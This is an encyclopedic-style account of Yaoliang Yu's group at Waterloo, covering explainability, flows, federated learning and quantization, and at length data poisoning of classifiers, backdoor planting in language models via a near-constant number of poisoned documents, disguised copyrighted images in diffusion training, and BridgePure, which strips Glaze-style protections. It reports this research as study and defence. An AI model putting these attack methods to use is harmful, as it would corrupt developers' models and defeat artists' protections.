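In practice, far fewer evaluations can be enough. Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on decision-tree models, whose exact values are quick to compute, using twelve datasets with 32 to 3,072 features. They used 1,000 evaluations per feature on most datasets and 20 per feature on the largest. Adalina did consistently well on values other than the Shapley value, for which kernelSHAP was sometimes much better. Li and colleagues suggest that kernelSHAP's lead may come from its ability to subtract an amount that grows with the size of the group.

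### Flows, games, federated learning and ProxConnect

Jaini and Yu worked together mainly on normalizing flows, which are generative models that turn random noise into data through reversible steps. This reversibility lets researchers calculate the exact likelihood of any example under the model. In *Sum-of-Squares Polynomial Flow* (2019), Jaini, Kira Selby and Yu built the steps from integrals of squared polynomials. Squares are never negative, so the integrals never decrease, which helps keep the steps reversible.

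Guojun Zhang studied minimax games, in which one player tries to lower a number while the other tries to raise it. Some generative models learn this way, but ordinary gradient steps can fail. Suppose the number is x × y, where the first player controls x and the second y. The solution is (0, 0), but a step of size 0.1 from (1, 1) leads to (0.9, 1.1), which is slightly further away. Zhang and Yu analysed when gradient methods converge in simple minimax games, and Zhang, Poupart and Yu later studied more general ones.

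In federated learning, many devices or organizations train a shared model without sending their data to a central computer. Hu, Zhang, Yu and Kiarash Shaloudegi treated each participant's loss as a separate objective and looked for updates that lower all the losses together. For cases where participants add different amounts of noise to protect their privacy, Malekmohammadi, Yu and Yang Cao gave the noisier updates less weight.

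ProxConnect is a theory of quantization, which saves memory and computation by storing a network's parameters at low precision, in the extreme case only as +1 or −1. BinaryConnect keeps a precise copy of each parameter, calculates the gradient at the rounded values and uses it to update the precise copy. It worked well, but researchers lacked a good theory of why. In 2021 Dockhorn, Yu, Partovi Nia and two others showed that the rounding is a proximal map for a penalty that is zero at the allowed values and infinite everywhere else. Other proximal maps can replace the rounding, including ones that pull the parameters gradually towards the allowed values. In 2023 Yiwei Lu, Yu, Partovi Nia and Xinlin Li extended the theory to methods that also change how the computer calculates the gradient.

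## Research on poisoned, copyrighted and private training data

Yiwei Lu also worked with Yu on data poisoning, in which someone adds corrupted examples to training data to change how the model behaves. This is a practical concern because developers collect much of their data from the public internet, where anyone can post. Their regular co-author on the subject is Gautam Kamath, a computer scientist at Waterloo and the Vector Institute who had earlier helped develop Sever, a defence that removes suspicious training examples. The three began with indiscriminate attacks, which aim to lower a model's overall accuracy rather than its accuracy on one chosen input.

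### Poisoning as a game

In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) treated data poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which one player moves first and the other responds. The attacker chooses the poisoned examples, and the developer then trains on the clean and poisoned data together, looking for parameters that give a low loss on the mixture. The attacker wants those parameters to do badly on other, clean data. This is hard because a poisoned example affects the result only through training, so the attacker has to predict how each change will shift the parameters.

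They tested their attack on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They added three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones and assumed the attacker knew the clean training data, the type of model and the training procedure.

On MNIST, the new attack lowered the accuracy of logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) by 2.8 percentage points, a small neural network by 1.5 and a convolutional network, the usual type for images, by 1.1. These losses are small, but the best earlier attack lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 points and took 2,153 hours to compute, compared with 75 hours for the new one. Mislabelling examples alone had almost no effect on the neural networks, even with as many mislabelled examples as clean ones.

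CIFAR-10 was easier to poison. A convolutional network lost 4.3 points of accuracy there, and ResNet-18, a standard image network, lost 5.5, which raised its error rate from 5.1% to 10.6%.

The order of play also mattered. When the developer moved first, the convolutional network on MNIST lost only 0.5 points.

The University of Waterloo cites this work as showing that modern networks are surprisingly robust to poisoning. That is fair for the attacks known in 2022, but a stronger attack might still work. Lu, Kamath and Yu therefore asked next whether the attacks failed because they were poorly optimized or because of a more basic limit.

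### How much poison an attacker needs

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) considers an attacker who has chosen a set of bad parameters and wants training to end there. Training can settle at those parameters only if the gradient there is zero. The clean data usually contributes a nonzero gradient at that point, so the poisoned data must contribute an equal and opposite one to cancel it.

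Let w be the target parameters, c the average gradient of the clean examples at w, p the average gradient of the poisoned ones, and r the number of poisoned examples per clean example. The two pulls cancel if

c + r × p = 0

Taking the inner product with w (the sum of the products of matching entries) gives

⟨w, c⟩ + r × ⟨w, p⟩ = 0

If ⟨w, c⟩ is positive, the poisoned examples must make ⟨w, p⟩ negative. In logistic regression there is a limit to how negative it can be. Let t be the model's score for an example, with the sign chosen so that t is positive when the model is right. The loss is log(1 + e^−t), and the example contributes

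−t / (1 + e^t)

to the inner product. An example that the model gets wrong has a negative t and contributes a positive amount, which makes matters worse for the attacker. An example that it gets right with great confidence contributes almost nothing, because e^t is huge. The most useful examples are in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^t × (t − 1) = 1, which holds at t ≈ 1.278, and the contribution there is 1 − t, or about −0.278. No poisoned example can do better, however extreme it is, so

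r ≥ ⟨w, c⟩ / 0.278

This matches the threshold that Lu and colleagues derived. With an inner product of 0.1, the attacker needs about 36 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. If the inner product is zero or negative, there is no minimum.

Ordinary least-squares regression lacks this protection because the gradient of the squared error grows without limit as an example becomes more extreme. An attacker can therefore produce any parameters they want with a tiny amount of poisoned data.

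For logistic regression, the condition is also sufficient if there are no limits on which examples the attacker can use. Lu and colleagues tested this on a toy dataset with four clusters of points, using target parameters that misclassify every point. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0% only once the amount of poison reached the threshold. For neural networks, the condition is necessary but may not be sufficient.

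They then tried larger models. They usually created a target by directly altering a trained model's parameters to ruin its accuracy, then searched for poisoned data that would make training produce the same parameters. When they used as much poisoned data as the threshold required, the loss in accuracy was within about two points of the target's. The table shows the results with only three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones.

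| Model and data | Threshold for the target, per 100 clean examples | Points lost to the 2022 attack | Points lost to the 2023 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 115 | 2.8 | 23.0 |
| Small neural network, MNIST | 248 | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 98 | 1.1 | 9.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 129 | 5.5 | 13.7 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 108 | 4.4 | 13.2 |

The attacker was far below the threshold in every row but still did considerable damage. With ten poisoned examples per 100, logistic regression lost 64 points. A model can avoid one particular set of bad parameters and still be harmed, because training may end at others that are nearly as bad.

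Waterloo overstates the result when it describes the threshold as the least poison with which any algorithm could induce abnormal behaviour, and adds that even logistic regression would take an exceedingly large amount before attacks became effective. The theorem limits which parameters an attacker can reach, but not how much accuracy a model can lose, and the experiments in the same paper show large losses from small amounts of poison.

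The thresholds in the table use the constant 0.278, which is for two classes. With ten classes, the proven constant is about four times as large, so the proven minimum is about a quarter of the figure shown. Lu and colleagues used the two-class constant because it predicted their results better.

Still, the new attack is less dangerous in practice than the table suggests. Some of its strength came from examples with values outside the range of the clean data. When Lu and colleagues kept the poison within that range, the loss fell from 23 points to 11 for logistic regression and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the convolutional network. Adding Sever reduced these to 9.7 and 4.4. The attacker also needs to know a lot about the model and its clean training data, which is often unrealistic.

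### Hidden triggers and single targets

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict the idea that attackers need a lot of poison. The researchers trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. They needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents at every size to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger, such as an unusual phrase in the input, that sets off unwanted behaviour. Since the largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, the share of poison needed fell by a similar factor.

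A backdoor is much easier to achieve than a general drop in accuracy. To make a model worse at ordinary tasks, the attacker has to overcome all the clean examples of those tasks. A rare trigger hardly appears in the clean data, so few clean examples counteract it. A model with a backdoor can also fit the clean data almost as well as a model without one, in which case the clean gradient is close to zero and so is the minimum from the 2023 theorem. The two results are therefore compatible, but the theorem gives developers little assurance against backdoors.

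Targeted attacks aim to make a model give one chosen image a particular wrong label without changing its other predictions. Yu, Kamath, Yiwei Lu and five others studied these attacks in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), first posted in September 2025 and since revised. Researchers usually report the average success rate over randomly chosen targets, which hides large differences between targets. On 100 CIFAR-10 images of planes, with 1% of the training data poisoned, a standard attack succeeded 79% of the time on average. It succeeded in every trial for 59% of the combinations of image and wrong label, but in fewer than 40% of trials for 17% of them.

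Xu and colleagues suspected that images that are easy to classify are hard to poison. To test this, they trained 100 clean models from different random starting points and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly throughout training. They then attacked the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images in each class, running 72,000 attacks in all. For images of planes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the high-scoring images and 94% on the low-scoring ones. A developer can calculate the score without running an attack and use it to decide which inputs need extra checks.

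The score works best at the extremes. Across 200 randomly chosen images from one class, its correlation with the success of the same attack was only −0.14, though it was −0.51 for a second attack. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with only 500 training images each, the score did not predict success consistently. Xu and colleagues think the models there had not learned the classes well enough for the score to be meaningful.

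They also applied the 2023 threshold to attacks on single images. The average minimum was between 0.04 and 0.34 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, depending on the image's class and the wrong label. By the same ten-class formula, the minimum for ruining ResNet-18's overall accuracy in the 2023 experiment was about 32 per 100, roughly a hundred or more times as high.

### Copyrighted images in disguise

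An attacker can also use poisoned data to make a model reproduce a copyrighted work. In the United States, a copyright owner alleging infringement must show that the accused had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. For an image generator, the obvious way to show access is to look for the work in the training data. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models*, showed that visually inspecting the training data is not enough to determine access.

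A latent diffusion model uses an encoder to compress each image into a shorter list of numbers, called a code, and learns to remove noise from these codes. Compression discards information, so two images that look very different can have nearly the same code. Lu and colleagues altered a harmless image so that it still looked harmless to a person but its code was close to that of a protected image.

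The researchers hid the letter A in photographs of a water bottle, three of Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* paintings in pictures with simple sketches of houses, and the style of *The Starry Night* in watercolours. These stood in for protected works, so they didn't need to be under copyright themselves. The researchers then gave three or four disguised images to textual inversion, a tool that teaches an existing generator a new concept from a few examples. The generator produced the letter, the sunflowers and the style, although the tool received only the disguised images.

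Hiding a symbol was easy with any background. The sunflower painting was harder to hide. The disguise failed on a white background and had to start from a blurred copy of the painting, with the house drawn on top. The main tests also taught new concepts to an already trained model from a handful of images, which is much easier than influencing a model trained on millions. Lu and colleagues did not establish how many disguised images that would take.

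Lu and colleagues proposed a two-step search for auditors. The auditor first compares the code of every training image with the code of the protected work. The auditor then runs any close match through the encoder and back through the decoder, which turns codes into images, to reveal the hidden picture. This worked on all their disguises, but it requires the full training set, the encoder and a particular work to look for. People viewing the training images on a search site would miss the disguises. Lu and colleagues also suggested widening the legal idea of access to cover any training image whose code is close to that of a protected work. They call this proposed legal test "acknowledgment".

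### Undoing data protection

Some artists try to keep their work out of image generators with tools such as Glaze and Mist, which make small changes to a picture so that models trained on it learn the wrong thing. Similar methods protect photographs from classifiers. These methods poison data to protect its owner, and they can be very effective because the owner changes every example, leaving no clean data to counteract the changes.

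*BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024; NeurIPS 2025) found that these tools are vulnerable because anyone can use them on any picture. Someone who has a few unprotected originals, perhaps from before the artist adopted the tool, can run them through it to get matching protected copies. Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion model on such pairs to turn protected images back into clean ones, then applied it to images whose originals were not in the training data.

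On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on clean images reached 94% accuracy. Each of nine protection methods reduced this to between 10% and 24%. With 500 pairs, equal to 1% of the training set, BridgePure restored accuracy to within a percentage point of the original for seven methods, and to 84% and 87% for the other two. With 4,000 pairs, accuracy was about 93% or higher for all nine. On a set of faces of 100 people, BridgePure used 500 pairs to raise accuracy from about 2% to almost the original 88% for two of three methods.

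For art, they used 20 paintings by Stanislav Voloshin, with his permission, and trained BridgePure on five or ten others. Models trained on the protected paintings produced images full of odd patterns, which disappeared after BridgePure cleaned the paintings. Waterloo's statement that five originals can be enough comes from this test. The test involved one artist and compared the results visually, so it is weaker evidence than the classification tests. For the classification tests, Wang and colleagues reported the best of several settings, which suits a study of the worst case but may overstate what an attacker would achieve on the first attempt.

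The attack fails if no suitable originals are available, though few working artists could be sure that none are. Wang and colleagues suggest that protection services check who owns an image before processing it. That would be difficult for Glaze because people run it on their own computers.

### Training on noisy images

Another way to protect private images is to add random noise to them before training. Yu, his doctoral student Haoye Lu, and Qifan Wu studied how to train a diffusion model on such images in *Stochastic Forward–Backward Deconvolution* (Lu, Wu and Yu, 2025), presented at ICML. In theory, a model can learn what clean images look like from noisy ones alone, because the statistics of the noise are known, but they showed that this would take an impractically large number of noisy images.

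Their solution is to train the model first on a small set of clean images. The model then removes as much noise as it can from the private images, trains on the results, and repeats. On CIFAR-10, *Stochastic Forward–Backward Deconvolution* reports a Fréchet inception distance of 6.31 when 4% of the images (2,000 of 50,000) are clean, and 3.58 when 10% are. This score compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

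Waterloo is generous in calling the quality at 4% "on par" with that of models trained only on clean images, because a few thousand more clean images cut the score by over 40%.

Waterloo also says the method has a "strong, rigorous privacy guarantee", whereas the guarantee in the paper's abstract is that the method learns the true distribution of the data. In privacy research, a rigorous guarantee usually means differential privacy, a proven limit on how much any one person's data can affect the result. Adding noise can provide this. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each lies between 0 and 1, the distance between two images can be as large as √3,072, or about 55. For noise alone to give a strong guarantee, its standard deviation on every number would have to be at least about that large, which would make the picture unrecognizable.

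Less noise still hides details and probably makes exact copying less likely. But it doesn't protect the clean images, so these must be free of private or copyrighted material, as *SFBD Flow*, the follow-up by Lu, Lo and Yu, specifies. Repeated images also weaken the protection. If the same photograph appears 100 times with fresh noise each time, averaging the copies cuts the noise to a tenth.

In the 2024 copyright paper, Yu and his co-authors had discussed another group's work on training with noisy data. They warned that it could hide copyright problems from an auditor, because the training images need not look like what the model generates. Noisy training may therefore protect a picture's details while making it harder to detect that the picture was used.

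The method is also awkward to run because it requires coordinating rounds of denoising and training. *Training Diffusion Models with Noisy Data via SFBD Flow* replaces these rounds with one continuous process.

### Public statements

Yu gave talks called "Data Poisoning: Hype or Real?" in 2023 and "Is Explainability A Game?" in 2024. In the impact statement of their 2024 copyright paper, Yu, Yiwei Lu, Kamath and two others wrote that they were "surprised at how easy it is for Generative AI to circumvent the copyright law", and that they thought human artists were already losing to generative AI. They also warned that AI companies might collect disguised images by accident and infringe copyright without knowing it.

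They acknowledged that others could use their method to conceal infringement, but believed computer scientists have a duty to reveal such possibilities and provide tools for detecting them. They hoped legal experts would take notice. The statement discusses only copyright, not other risks from AI.
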